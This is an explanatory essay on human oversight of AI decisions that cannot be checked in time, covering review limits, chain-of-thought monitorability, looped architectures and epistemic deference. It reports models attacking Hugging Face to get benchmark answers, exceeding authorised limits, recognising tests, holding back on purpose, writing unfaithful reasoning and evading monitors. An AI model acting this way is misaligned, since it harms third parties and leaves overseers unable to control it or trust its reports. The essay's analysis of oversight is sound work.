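# Human oversight of AI decisions whose reasoning cannot be verified in real time

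## What does it mean that an AI decision cannot be checked as it happens?

Human oversight of an AI system is a person's ability to understand, question, stop or reverse what the system does, and the authority to do so. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines it as deliberately monitoring a system and intervening to reduce its risks. Intervening requires enough understanding to see that something is wrong and enough control to act on it. Many AI systems now recommend or make decisions too quickly, in too great a number, or through reasoning too difficult for the people responsible to check before the decisions take effect. Those people can rely on the output anyway, delay the decision, or stop sharing it with the system.

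A coding agent shows the problem on a small scale. It is a program built on a language model that reads files, writes code and runs commands step by step on a developer's computer. In the manual mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the program stops before running a command and shows a prompt to approve or refuse it. If the command deletes a folder of old test data, the folder is safe until the developer approves. The files are then gone within a second, and the developer cannot recover them without a backup.

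The decision window is the time between an AI system's output and the last moment when someone can prevent its effect. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy authority for the EU's own institutions, describes a "critical window" of this kind in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) and considers oversight at that stage the most consequential. In the folder example, the window lasts until the developer answers the prompt. Even when the window is long, people may not use it to check the decision. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), developers face dozens or hundreds of important security decisions a day in such prompts, often in the middle of other work, and approve 97% of them.

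### Four reasons why checking fails

There may be too little time to check a decision before it takes effect. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), the mathematician Norbert Wiener gave the example of a car that may hit a wall before its driver has seen the danger and reacted. More time solves this problem, but adding people does not, since ten passengers watching the road will not stop the car any sooner than one.

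There may also be too many decisions to check. If a group of agents takes 10,000 actions in an eight-hour day and each action deserves ten seconds of human attention, the review takes nearly 28 hours. One reviewer can check 360 actions an hour while 1,250 arrive, so if every action has to wait for review, the queue grows by 890 an hour. Adding reviewers solves this problem, and four could keep up if none of them paused. But ten seconds is only enough to read a short command, and hardly enough to find out what else depends on the folder that the command deletes. At a minute each, the same day's actions need about 167 hours of review, which would take 21 people working full shifts.

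Sometimes giving a reviewer more time or more colleagues does not help, because the AI's reasoning is hidden or only partly recorded. A language model works by doing arithmetic on very large arrays of numbers, which a reviewer cannot read as an argument. Many models also write out a chain of thought, which is text produced while they work towards an answer. But Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that this text may not reflect what drove an agent's actions. They add that even a simple question, such as why an agent chose one tool or changed its plan, can be impossible to answer in practice.

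Finally, the reviewer may see all of the reasoning but lack the expertise to judge it. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of an experienced developer who has an agent write code in an unfamiliar programming language. According to the EDPS, operators who face highly specialised data often feel unqualified to challenge the output. Extra time helps only if the reviewer can use it to learn the subject, and there is rarely enough time for that before a decision is due. Wiener thought that people might in principle come to understand every element of a machine's behaviour, but he saw no guarantee that they would do so within "any given number of years or generations". Extra reviewers with the same training will tend to miss the same errors. A better-qualified reviewer may catch them, but no such reviewer can be found where the machine outperforms every available expert.

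An organisation that responds to every oversight failure with longer deadlines or more staff will fix short review windows and long queues, but not failures that occur because the AI's reasoning is hidden or reviewers lack the competence to judge it. Its review process will also be larger and slower.

### Checking an output and checking the reasoning behind it

Verification means establishing that an output, or the reasoning behind it, is sound by a check that does not depend on the system's own word. A good enough check of the output can make the reasoning irrelevant, whether that reasoning is hidden or too hard to follow. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) gives the example of two 1,000-digit prime numbers multiplied together. Recovering the primes from the product is practically impossible, but checking a proposed answer takes a split second. The person checking only has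 to multiply the two proposed numbers and does not need to know how the machine found them.

*Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives examples of tasks that take much less time to check than to do, about the same time, or much more. A sudoku takes a long time to solve but almost none to check. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work to check as to do, and following someone else's data-processing code can take as long as writing it afresh. Fact-checking an essay may take longer than writing it. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a few seconds, but finding out whether it benefits the general population would take years.

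These cases differ in how much the check has to cover. A finished sudoku contains all the evidence needed to check it, and the rules are few. The evidence about the diet lies in the future health of a great many people. Claims that something is absent, such as "This command will do no harm", are hard to check for the same reason. If a colleague points to a flaw in a program, a developer can usually confirm it quickly, but to confirm that the program has no flaws, the developer must consider every way it might fail.

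People can do some of the work of checking before the decision. An answer key makes it trivial to mark a competition problem, and a thorough set of tests does the same for checking code. *LLM's Verification Problem* (2026) adds proof assistants such as Lean, which check a mathematical proof step by step, and links that a model may have invented, which a person can check by clicking. Such preparation can make a check possible in a window that would otherwise be far too short. But tests catch only the errors they cover. Mitchell and colleagues report that experienced developers tend to assume code that passes its tests is correct, and they list this assumption among the shortcuts that weaken oversight.

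An agent's actions can be harder to check than its code. A reviewer can test code by running it somewhere it can do no harm. But the obvious way to find out what a deletion does is to carry it out, and by then it is too late to stop it. Unless the reviewer can try the command on a copy first, they have to either predict its effect or examine the agent's reasons for proposing it. If the only record of those reasons is the agent's own account, reading it is useful but does not amount to verification.

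### From process control to AI agents

The problem is much older than language models. In 1960 Wiener warned that people might understand how a machine had done its task only long after it had finished, when their criticism would come too late to matter. The classic statement is *Ironies of Automation* (1983) by Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied the operators of industrial plants. Bainbridge observed that engineers install automatic control because it does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to monitor whether it is working. If designers can specify the decisions fully, a computer will make them more quickly than a person, weigh more dimensions and apply more exact criteria. The operator therefore cannot check in real time that the computer is following its rules, and can only judge at some higher level whether its decisions look acceptable. Bainbridge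 called this "an impossible task", since human judgement is a poor standard for accepting or rejecting the decisions of a computer that was installed because that judgement was not good enough.

Citing earlier studies of vigilance, she also wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. By that measure, the 28 hours of review in the example above would take about 56 separate stints. Alarms can do the watching instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarms fail. She used *irony* to mean a result directly opposite to what one might expect, and *The ironies of human factors* (2025) defines it more specifically as a solution that expands the problem it was meant to solve.

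AI agents make the problem Bainbridge described harder in at least one respect. Her operator lacked the time to check the computer against its rules, but an engineer could still do so afterwards because somebody had written the rules down. A language model learns its behaviour in training, so there are no such written rules to check it against. Agents also take many steps, faster than users can meaningfully review them. Mitchell and colleagues observe that the overseer is now usually the user, who is trying to get something else done at the same time. They also argue that extended use of such systems weakens the skills needed to oversee them.

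### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

Engineers and officials usually describe the human part in these arrangements by its place in relation to a "loop", meaning the cycle in which a system senses, decides and acts. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, finds the phrase in a 1965 review for NASA that sorted control systems into those with a human in the loop and those without. The definitions most people now use come from the debate on autonomous weapons, where Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) set out three arrangements:

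- Human in the loop: the weapon selects targets and delivers force only on a human command.
- Human on the loop: the weapon does so under the oversight of an operator who can override it.
- Human out of the loop: the weapon does so without any human input or interaction.

The definitions also apply to other systems, and they differ in what happens when nobody responds during the decision window. With a person in the loop, the system waits until somebody answers the prompt. With a person on the loop, the system acts when the window closes unless the person objects, even if the person wasn't looking. With people out of the loop, nobody is there to intervene during the window, though people may still exercise a slower kind of oversight. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight, in which developers study results over days or weeks and then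 retrain or redesign the system. Systemic oversight can prevent future harm, but it comes too late to stop the current harm.

DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, thinks the Defense Department should drop the vocabulary. One of his objections is that the label depends on which task counts as the loop. A driver using adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car in front, is in the loop if the task is driving the car, but only on it if the task is managing speed and distance. Another is that the phrase sets no threshold for how much the human must contribute. Both objections are sound, and Human Rights Watch had already partly conceded the second by counting an on-the-loop weapon as fully autonomous when the supervision is too limited to matter. The terms are still useful for describing what happens when the person does nothing, but they do not indicate whether the person can do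 anything worthwhile.

### Relying, slowing down and withdrawing

When people cannot verify an output within the decision window, they have three options. One is reliance, in which a person still makes the decision but acts on the output without verifying it. For example, the developer is relying on the output if they approve the deletion because this agent has handled such folders well before.

Slowing down means allowing more time to check each decision, or reducing the rate of decisions. The developer leaves the prompt open and looks up what uses the folder. Bainbridge went further, writing that if the operator must monitor the details, the computer has to decide by methods and at a rate that the operator can follow, even when this is technically less efficient.

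Withdrawal means ending the shared decision, either by ceding it to the machine or by taking it back. Ceding a decision means letting the machine decide and act with no person involved in that particular case. A developer does this by switching off the prompts or by using Anthropic's automatic mode, in which a second program screens the agent's actions. Anthropic began making this mode the default for many users in August 2026. Taking a decision back means ending the machine's part in it, so that people decide or nothing happens. The developer refuses the command and either sorts through the folder by hand or keeps it.

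Bainbridge says plants that fail within seconds need a reliable automatic response, whatever the cost. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she says nobody should build the plant. She recommends automatic shutdown where shutting down is simple and cheap. This works only where there is a safe default, a state that does little harm if no one decides anything or the system stops, and an aircraft in the air has no such state.

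In practice, whether a person is relying on an AI or ceding the decision to it depends on whether they might have decided otherwise. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even against other available evidence, can gradually remove that possibility. The European Data Protection Supervisor holds that a process is in effect automated if operators accept an output mainly because an automated system produced it. Some scholars call this "quasi-automation". One example is the Polish employment service, which used an algorithm from 2014 to 2019 to sort job seekers into three categories of support. Client advisers had the authority to override the result, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to do so, and some local managers discouraged or forbade it.

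The forms would have recorded a human decision in each of those cases. When an office cedes decisions to a system by habit rather than openly, it keeps counting the adviser as the safeguard and doesn't see that it needs another. Gaube and colleagues call this an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so. The EDPS therefore recommends that where operators rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should by default treat the system as if it were operating autonomously and design the oversight to match.

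## How much of an AI system's reasoning can people read, and does it show what the system did?

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It chooses each token by passing the text so far through layers of arithmetic on long lists of numbers called activations. People cannot follow those numbers, but they can read the tokens, including the chain of thought that a model writes before it answers. An agent about to delete a folder might write that the folder holds old test data, that a search of the project found no program using it, and that deletion is therefore safe. A developer who knows that a second project shares the folder can see from this text that the agent's mistake was to search only one project, which the delete command alone would not show.

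*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) introduced the technique of including a few worked examples, with their intermediate steps, in the prompt. A large enough model would then write out its own steps, and so use more computation on problems that needed more steps. Developers have since used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, to train their models to write out steps.

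There are two reasons to expect the text to reveal something about how a model reached its result. The first is that in a transformer, the usual design for language models, a higher layer's results can influence a lower layer only through a token the model has already written, as the talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* explains. A model with 100 layers therefore has about 100 steps to work something out before it writes a token, and any longer calculation has to pass through the text.

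The other reason is training. In *An Alien Mind*, Jakub Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that if developers reward only the result, a model has no direct incentive to keep a bad intention out of its chain of thought. He writes that OpenAI hid the chain of thought from users of its first reasoning model mainly to protect the text from training pressure.

### What the text can leave out

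Faithfulness is the degree to which a chain of thought reflects the computation that produced the output. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, describe three ways it can fail. First, a model may settle on an answer as soon as it has read the prompt and then write plausible reasons for it. If the agent decided what to do when it read the user's request to "clean up", its remarks about old test data only justify that decision. Second, a model may need the extra computation that comes with writing more tokens, even though the words don't describe that computation. Third, the choice and order of words may carry information that an ordinary reader cannot see, which researchers call steganography.

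Many reviewers never see the chain of thought. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) distinguish between the raw text, the summary that a provider may release in its place, and the explanation that reaches the user. A summary can drop the hesitations and corrections a reviewer needs to judge how sure the model was, and it can make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. Sometimes there is no summary either. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found up to 80% of the reasoning summaries missing when it ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on long simulated cybersecurity tasks. The findings are in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's account of that model's tests and risks.

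Even a faithful chain of thought shows at best why an AI system acted. The log of commands and their results shows what it did. For example, an agent may write that it will back up a folder first and then never run the backup. A reviewer who compares the chain of thought with the log no longer depends entirely on the system's own account.

### Five conditions for useful monitoring

Monitorability is the degree to which a reader of a model's reasoning and actions can tell when it is misbehaving. Davies and Bearman break it down into five conditions:

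1. The chain of thought exists, and the model needs it for complex reasoning.
2. People can read it.
3. It is faithful.
4. The monitor, meaning the person or program that reads it, catches harmful behaviour.
5. Reading it reveals more than the actions alone would.

The order matters because the later conditions are irrelevant if an earlier one fails. For example, if the system writes down none of its reasoning, even a perfectly attentive monitor has nothing to read.

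A model can write a chain of thought that it does not need, which gives readers a false sense of security. Davies and Bearman therefore want developers to give qualified outsiders the raw text and relevant details of the model's architecture. Outsiders also need the raw text to repeat the developers' other measurements.

One proposed readability score runs from 0 (unintelligible) to 4 (easy to follow), and a language model assigns it after researchers have calibrated the model against human ratings. UK AISI could generally understand Astra's raw reasoning, but found it more compressed than that of earlier OpenAI models, with more phrases whose meaning was unclear. In a report on misbehaving agents, OpenAI printed plain-language versions beside the original reasoning.

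Researchers need several tests of faithfulness because no single test catches every kind of failure. They can add a hint to the prompt, see whether it changes the answer, and then check whether the chain of thought mentions it. They can damage the chain of thought and see whether the answer gets worse, as it should if the model was using it. They can also reword the chain of thought without changing its meaning. If performance drops, the model was relying on something in the exact wording that a reader could not see. In a hint test of Astra, OpenAI added material to a set of health questions. The material shifted the model's answers, but the chain of thought gave reasons that looked independent of it. Astra's final answers acknowledged the influence more often than those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, so on these questions they were in one respect a better guide to what had influenced the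 model than its chain of thought was.

Readable reasoning is of little use if the monitor misjudges it. Li and colleagues gave a jury of three language models some computer code, another model's reasoning about its security flaws, that model's answer and the correct answer. For one model's analyses, the jury's verdicts were exactly right 42% of the time, while calling every analysis correct would have scored 53%. Across three models, the jury marked only 4 of 34 wrong analyses as incorrect. In one wrong analysis, a model claimed that a certain character would make a program write past the end of its allotted memory. The jury accepted this unanimously, but the flaw did not exist because all the functions involved stop at that character. Two human experts given the same material agreed with each other moderately well. These results don't settle whether better automated checkers would succeed.

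A fair test must also count false alarms, since a monitor that flags everything catches every bad case. OpenAI's score depends on the share of bad cases the monitor flags and the share of harmless ones it clears. If the two are multiplied, a monitor that flags 90% of the bad cases and clears 80% of the harmless ones scores 0.72, and one that flags everything scores zero.

Reading a model's chain of thought as well as its actions helps more with some kinds of harm than others. A command that deletes a customer database is suspicious even without the reasoning behind it. But if a model does badly on a safety test, its actions look the same whether it lacked the ability or held back on purpose, and only its reasoning might show which. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors that could read the chain of thought outperformed those given only the actions, and that longer chains were usually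 easier to monitor.

Davies and Bearman checked what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had disclosed up to mid-October 2026, before GPT-6.2, Claude 5.2 and the later Gemini 4 models. Of five conditions, all three companies reported fully on one, how much the chain of thought adds to monitoring, and only partly on the other four. They used different tests and definitions, so nobody can rank their models by monitorability from the published figures.

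### Reasoning without written text

The most basic of the five conditions, that the model needs its chain of thought, is also the one most at risk of failing. *Think Fast* (June 2026) measured how much models can do without a chain of thought. Researchers gave models problems from several dozen test sets, including mathematics, puzzles and code, and for most sets required an immediate short answer. They estimated how long each problem would take a person and fitted a curve to find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. For the leading models, this length was a little over three minutes, and it had been doubling about every 373 days.

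UK AISI made a similar measurement with competition mathematics in September 2026 and got 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.9 minutes for GPT-6 Astra. At the pace *Think Fast* found, that increase would have taken just over three years. The two studies used different problems, and UK AISI warns that its figure for Astra may be too high if some of its test problems were in the training data. But even half that figure would be far above the earlier trend.

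Tests can greatly underestimate how much a model depends on writing out its reasoning, because many models do so even when told not to. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, found that 16 of 20 published comparisons had no safeguard against this. When they told 29 models with downloadable weights to show no working, the models still answered at length a third of the time. The most accurate of the 36 models they tested scored only 2.7 points higher with chain-of-thought prompting than when asked to answer directly, but 16 points higher than when forced to.

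How much the chain of thought helps oversight depends on how much reasoning a harmful decision takes. A plan to break into a well-protected network probably still takes more reasoning than a model can do between two tokens, so parts of it should appear in the text. A person can decide to delete a folder without asking in a few seconds, and a model may do so without writing out its reasoning. Developers also get hundreds of approval prompts for decisions of that size, so the chain of thought may be least informative where reviewers have the least time for other checks.

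### Recurrent depth

A change of architecture can also let a model do more between one token and the next. Recurrent depth, or looped computation, works as follows:

1. The model turns the text so far into activations, as usual.
2. The activations pass through a block of layers.
3. The model sends the result back to the start of the same block without writing anything.
4. After a set number of rounds, it chooses a token, adds it to the text and begins again.

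Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, give the example of a model that runs through its 48 layers four times. It does 192 layers' worth of work for each token but is no larger than a 48-layer model. If only some layers repeat, the total is the number of layers that run once plus the number of repeated layers times the number of rounds. A model with 20 layers that run once and 10 that run four times therefore does 60 layers' worth of work for each token.

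Looped models can match ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power, according to studies reported in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model...* (Kahn, 2026). Their repeated rounds of computation, however, leave no text for people to read. A looped model can still write a chain of thought, but it can do more reasoning before it has to write any of it down.

Wang and colleagues tested whether more rounds make the chain of thought less informative. They put a hint to the answer in each prompt and had a monitor judge whether the reasoning acknowledged using it. When they told a small looped model not to mention the hint, its score on logic problems fell from 77.9% with four rounds to 41.8% with eight. Scores also fell in science and engineering but stayed fairly stable on the other five tasks. Looped models as a group did no worse than ordinary models of similar size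 or depth. The results suggest that loops alone don't necessarily ruin monitorability, but the models were small, so the results are weak evidence of how a system of Astra's size would behave.

In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) propose comparing architectures before training by their opaque serial depth, which is roughly the largest number of steps a model can compute in a row before the result has to appear as readable text. In an ordinary transformer, this depth is proportional to the number of layers, and it has grown slowly in recent years. Some experimental designs also carry unreadable activations forward from one token to the next, so the chain of unread steps can run the whole length of the text. For a model with 100 layers that writes 1,000 tokens, the limit would rise from about 100 steps to about 100,000. Sheffield and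 colleagues regard the measure as a complement to direct tests of monitorability, because it ignores changes in later training that can make the text more or less informative.

### What the developers disclosed

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and reported that it was better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol (it kept closer to what people wanted and permitted) but harder to monitor. The figures below come from OpenAI's own tests, except the two from UK AISI.

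| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Flags for serious misbehaviour in 54,218 simulated coding tasks | 73 | 34 |
| Went beyond the authorised target in a test informed by the Hugging Face incident | 48% | 0% |
| Reasoning in the simulated coding tasks showed awareness of a possible test | 2.8% | 9.6% |
| Length of mathematics problem solved half the time without written reasoning (UK AISI) | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
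| Followed instructions about the form of its own chain of thought (UK AISI) | 48% | 93% |

Most of the loss in monitorability came from shorter chains of thought. Astra wrote nothing or almost nothing more often than Sol did, and what it did write often left out the evidence a monitor needed. When Astra's chains were as long as Sol's, most of the gap closed. Monitors that saw only actions did better with Astra than with Sol, but those that saw both reasoning and actions generally did worse with Astra.

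The last row of the table concerns controllability, a model's ability to shape its written reasoning on request. A typical test asks a model to reason only in lower-case letters or to avoid certain words. The ability is harmless in itself, but a model that has it might also be able to shape its reasoning to evade a monitor. OpenAI's tests showed that models can sometimes evade monitors when told to. It found no sign that Astra could conceal long reasoning inside unrelated text, and concluded that the risk may be largely confined to tasks that need no written reasoning.

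OpenAI justified the release by Astra's better alignment, but the loss of monitorability weakens the evidence for that too. A model may behave better when it recognises a test, and researchers rely largely on its chain of thought to tell whether it has. OpenAI repeated the comparison using only the coding tasks where neither model's reasoning mentioned a test, and Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. This is useful evidence, but it cannot rule out cases where Astra recognised a test without mentioning it. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found signs of test awareness in 41% to 51% of Astra's runs, depending on how much reasoning it allowed. It concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its own short evaluation of Astra were little evidence for or against the model's alignment.

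The other two developers reported milder changes. According to Davies and Bearman, Google DeepMind found Gemini 4 Argon's monitorability "more challenging compared to past models", but its reasoning was still legible and showed no spontaneous attempts at concealment. Its controllability was no higher than an earlier Gemini model's once the testers allowed for length. Anthropic raised concerns similar to OpenAI's about its most powerful models and reported slightly higher controllability for Claude Mythos 5.1. It also continued to find some unfaithful reasoning, though less in more powerful models.

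### The dispute over the cause

Shortly before the release, The Information reported that Astra used recurrent depth. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote on X that if this was true, OpenAI seemed to be breaking one of the industry's few red lines. Another safety researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that Astra appeared to solve hard competition problems "entirely in its head". Pachocki replied that he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting", and that the depth of computation in OpenAI's current models was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. OpenAI has not categorically confirmed the design. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* accepts that Pachocki's reply eased the worst fears, but still describes the design as a step towards more opaque reasoning.

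Pachocki and his critics agree on more than their exchange suggests. TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) points out that people on both sides had helped write *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by about forty researchers that asked developers to measure monitorability, publish the results and weigh them before training or releasing a model. Three days after Astra's release, Pachocki wrote that OpenAI's ability to rely on chain-of-thought monitoring was "progressively diminishing". He gave three causes, none of which was recurrent depth. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, which developers do have to supervise. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing anything.

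The published evidence partly supports Pachocki's view of the cause. If Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, depth alone can hardly explain why Astra can do more than eight times as much as Sol without writing. Wang and colleagues' results also count against blaming loops in general. But the depth figure is OpenAI's own, and it describes a limit on the model's consecutive steps, not what the model learns to do within them. It therefore doesn't show that monitorability has not declined.

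If Pachocki is right, a ban on looped models would not stop the decline, because ordinary improvement would continue it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and one of his critics, answered that others might go further with such designs even if OpenAI did not. *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026), from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, would have developers report opaque serial depth with outside verification, let third parties run their own tests, and publish a policy on how they trade performance against monitorability. It would also cover unreleased prototypes. The proposal makes sense whichever side is right about Astra, because outsiders cannot currently settle the question. OpenAI has said that it will not accept further losses of monitorability beyond a limit without new ways to show that its models are aligned, but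 it has not published the limit.

### Reading afterwards and reading in time

In July 2026, several OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, without being instructed to. According to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable*, the aim was to obtain the answers to a benchmark test. OpenAI and outside investigators later reconstructed what had happened, and Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that reading the models' chains of thought was one of the only ways to do this. The chains of thought were readable, but they did not prevent the attack because OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitoring was not running on those models at the time. OpenAI has said that the monitoring would probably have caught the activity.

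Reading the reasoning afterwards still helped investigators explain the attack and helped OpenAI build the test in which Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did. This is systemic oversight, and it came too late to prevent the attack on Hugging Face.

To stop an attack, someone has to read the reasoning within the decision window, which is difficult because there is so much of it. Suppose each of the 10,000 actions in the earlier example comes with 200 words of reasoning. At 250 words a minute, a person would need about 133 hours to read one day's output, nearly five times as long as it takes to glance at the commands. One researcher who analysed the incident concluded that people cannot realistically monitor so much activity without more AI.

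OpenAI has since assigned the first reading to a program, which monitors all of Astra's tool use inside and outside the company. The internal system also pages people who can stop the work. The alert is useful only if they respond before the harm is done. They may have time to stop an intrusion that unfolds over several hours, but not a deletion that takes less than a second, unless the agent has to wait for the monitor's result before it acts.

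An agent can exceed the limits of its task even when its readable reasoning addresses them. In one set of simulated cybersecurity exercises, UK AISI examined a subset of runs chosen as likely to lead Astra to exceed its limits. Astra's chain of thought included reasoning about those limits in every run, but the model often exceeded them anyway.

### What reading the activations can add

Even when a model writes nothing, researchers can examine its activations, the numbers it computes internally. They usually use a probe, a small program that they train to recognise a property from those numbers, such as whether the model has identified a security flaw. Li and colleagues found that probes could tell quite reliably which steps appeared in a model's reasoning, but a program that read only the text did about as well. They then suppressed the pattern of activations linked to identifying a flaw,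 and the model's verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases. Suppressing random patterns changed between 5 and 11 verdicts, so the flaw-related pattern had a modest influence on the answers.

Probes can provide evidence that does not depend on what a model writes, and they could raise an alarm even when the chain of thought is empty. But a probe detects only the property that researchers trained it to find, and it gives a reviewer no argument to follow or dispute. Pachocki hopes to combine probes with chain-of-thought monitoring. Until such tools offer insight similar to that from reading the chain of thought, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, advises developers to count the harm to monitoring as a significant drawback of any architecture that moves reasoning out of the text.

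## When is it reasonable to rely on an output nobody has checked?

People already rely on many things they cannot check. Patients take drugs without repeating the trials, and travellers board aircraft without inspecting the engines. In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) listed beliefs he held without evidence, including that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car kept stalling because of its carburettor. He could imagine investigating any one of these beliefs but not all of them.

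Refusing to rely on an unchecked output can also do harm. Suppose 10,000 patients have a treatable disease, and doctors detect it in 85% of them while an AI system detects it in 92%. A health service that rejects the system because nobody can follow its reasoning misses 700 more patients. If the system also raises fewer false alarms, the service pays for more needless tests too.

### Depending on someone else's reasons

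The philosopher Hardwig argued that a patient can have good reasons to believe a diagnosis without having any evidence for it, as long as the patient has good reasons to believe that the doctor has good reasons. The patient may be unable to judge the doctor's evidence, or even to understand it. Hardwig thought that people who insisted on judging everything for themselves would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs.

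Hardwig's main example was a particle physics paper with 99 authors. The teams spent about 50 person-years making equipment and perhaps another 50 collecting data. One group of 40 people then spent about 60 person-years analysing a third of the data. Many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in the paper. Hardwig concluded that either a person can know something without having the evidence for it, or only the group as a whole knows it.

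On this view, a layperson may raise objections but has to let the expert decide whether they are good. Hardwig thought a layperson could still reasonably refuse to defer if the expert had an interest in the outcome, was lying, or was covering for colleagues. If the best experts disagree, the layperson should suspend belief or admit to choosing on some other basis.

Hardwig's argument applies only partly to AI. His chain of trust has to end with someone who has the evidence, and he expected other experts to catch colleagues who were biased or dishonest. With a language model, perhaps nobody has the evidence in a form people can examine. If so, the user needs a different reason to rely on the output, usually how often such outputs have been right.

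### Should the machine's judgement replace one's own?

If a source is right more often than its user, the user might do best to stop weighing the matter and accept its answer. This idea comes from legal philosophy. In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz asks what could justify subjecting one person's will to another's. His "normal justification thesis" is roughly that people should follow an authority if that makes them more likely to do what they have good reason to do than trying to work it out themselves. Himma, in *Just cause you're smarter than me doesn't give you a right*, quotes Raz's further claim that an authority's decision "is also meant to replace the reasons on which it depends". For example, two business partners who take a dispute to an arbitrator gain nothing if each then weighs the ruling against their own view of the case.

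Zagzebski (2014), in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, applies the same idea to belief. If I judge conscientiously that I am more likely to reach the truth by believing an authority than by working the question out myself, then the authority's belief should replace my other reasons, not just add to them. According to a review of her book *Epistemic Authority* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she counts even thermometers and GPS systems as authorities in this sense. An AI system could therefore qualify without having beliefs or intentions.

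A doctor who overrules a more accurate system can make the final decisions less accurate. Suppose that on a yes-or-no question the system is right in 95% of cases and the doctor in 80%, and that their errors are unrelated. They will disagree in 23% of cases, and the system will be right in 19 of every 23 disagreements. If the doctor overrules the system in a random half of their disagreements, accuracy falls from 95% to 87.5%.

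The doctor could instead treat the output as one reason among others. In this example, a doctor who combines the two judgements correctly still follows the system whenever the two disagree, but with 83% confidence instead of 95%. The diagnosis is the same either way, but a doctor who also weighs their own reasons knows which cases most deserve a second look.

In *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015), Christoph Jäger objects to fully replacing one's own reasons with an authority's. On Zagzebski's view, a doctor who had already reached the right diagnosis would have to set aside the evidence that led to it. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, argues that such objections are stronger for AI than for human experts. A system's success can wrongly persuade users that it has taken their reasons into account. It may give no sign of uncertainty when it is wrong.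 And if its reasoning is hidden, users give up their own reasons without getting any to replace them.

Lange proposes that users should defer by default to a system that has proved more reliable than they are, but withhold or reconsider their deference in four situations:

- The question lies outside the area in which people have validated the system.
- There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
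- A comparably reliable person or system disagrees.
- The user has a reason of their own that the system plausibly did not consider.

The developer who knows that a second project uses the folder has a reason of the last kind, so they should not approve the deletion, no matter how good the agent's record is.

Outside these four situations, Lange's user follows the system just as Zagzebski's does, so the proposal depends on how well people can spot them. That takes knowledge and time, and automation bias makes it harder. Users may also be unable to tell what an opaque system considered. Lange suggests that they give the system the extra reason and ask for a new assessment.

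Challenging an answer can help if the user supplies new information, but an objection alone is a poor test of whether the answer is right. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) asked 14 language models questions and then challenged their answers with scripted remarks such as "That's completely false". The models apologised to, praised or sided with the user in 85% of 32,340 replies, but kept their original claim in 65%. The share of replies that dropped the claim ranged from 0.8% for GPT-5.2 to 40% for a small DeepSeek model. Whether a model backs down may therefore depend more on which model it is than on whether the user is right.

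### Reliability without an explanation

Scientists met a similar problem with computer simulations, which go through more steps than anyone could follow. Durán and Formanek (2018) argue in *Grounds for trust* that researchers can still have good reason to believe a simulation's results if the simulation is a reliable process, meaning one that produces trustworthy results most of the time. They build on the philosopher Alvin Goldman. In his example, a good cup of espresso makes it more likely that the next cup will be good if it came from a reliable machine, but not if a bad machine made it by luck.

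Researchers do not have to follow every step, on this account, but they do need grounds for calling the process reliable. Durán and Formanek give four:

- Verification and validation. Engineers use "verification" here in a narrow sense, for checking that a program correctly solves the mathematical model behind it. Validation compares the results with the real world.
- Robustness analysis, which finds out whether models with different structures give the same result.
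- The history of successes and failures with such programs.
- Expert knowledge, which they consider rather weak on its own.

These grounds need support in turn, because a faulty test can make a bad simulation look reliable. Durán and Formanek admit they cannot say where this chain of support ends.

There is less reason to rely on unchecked output from a language model than from a conventional simulation, because there are no written rules to check the model against. Reliance therefore has to be based mostly on validation and past performance.

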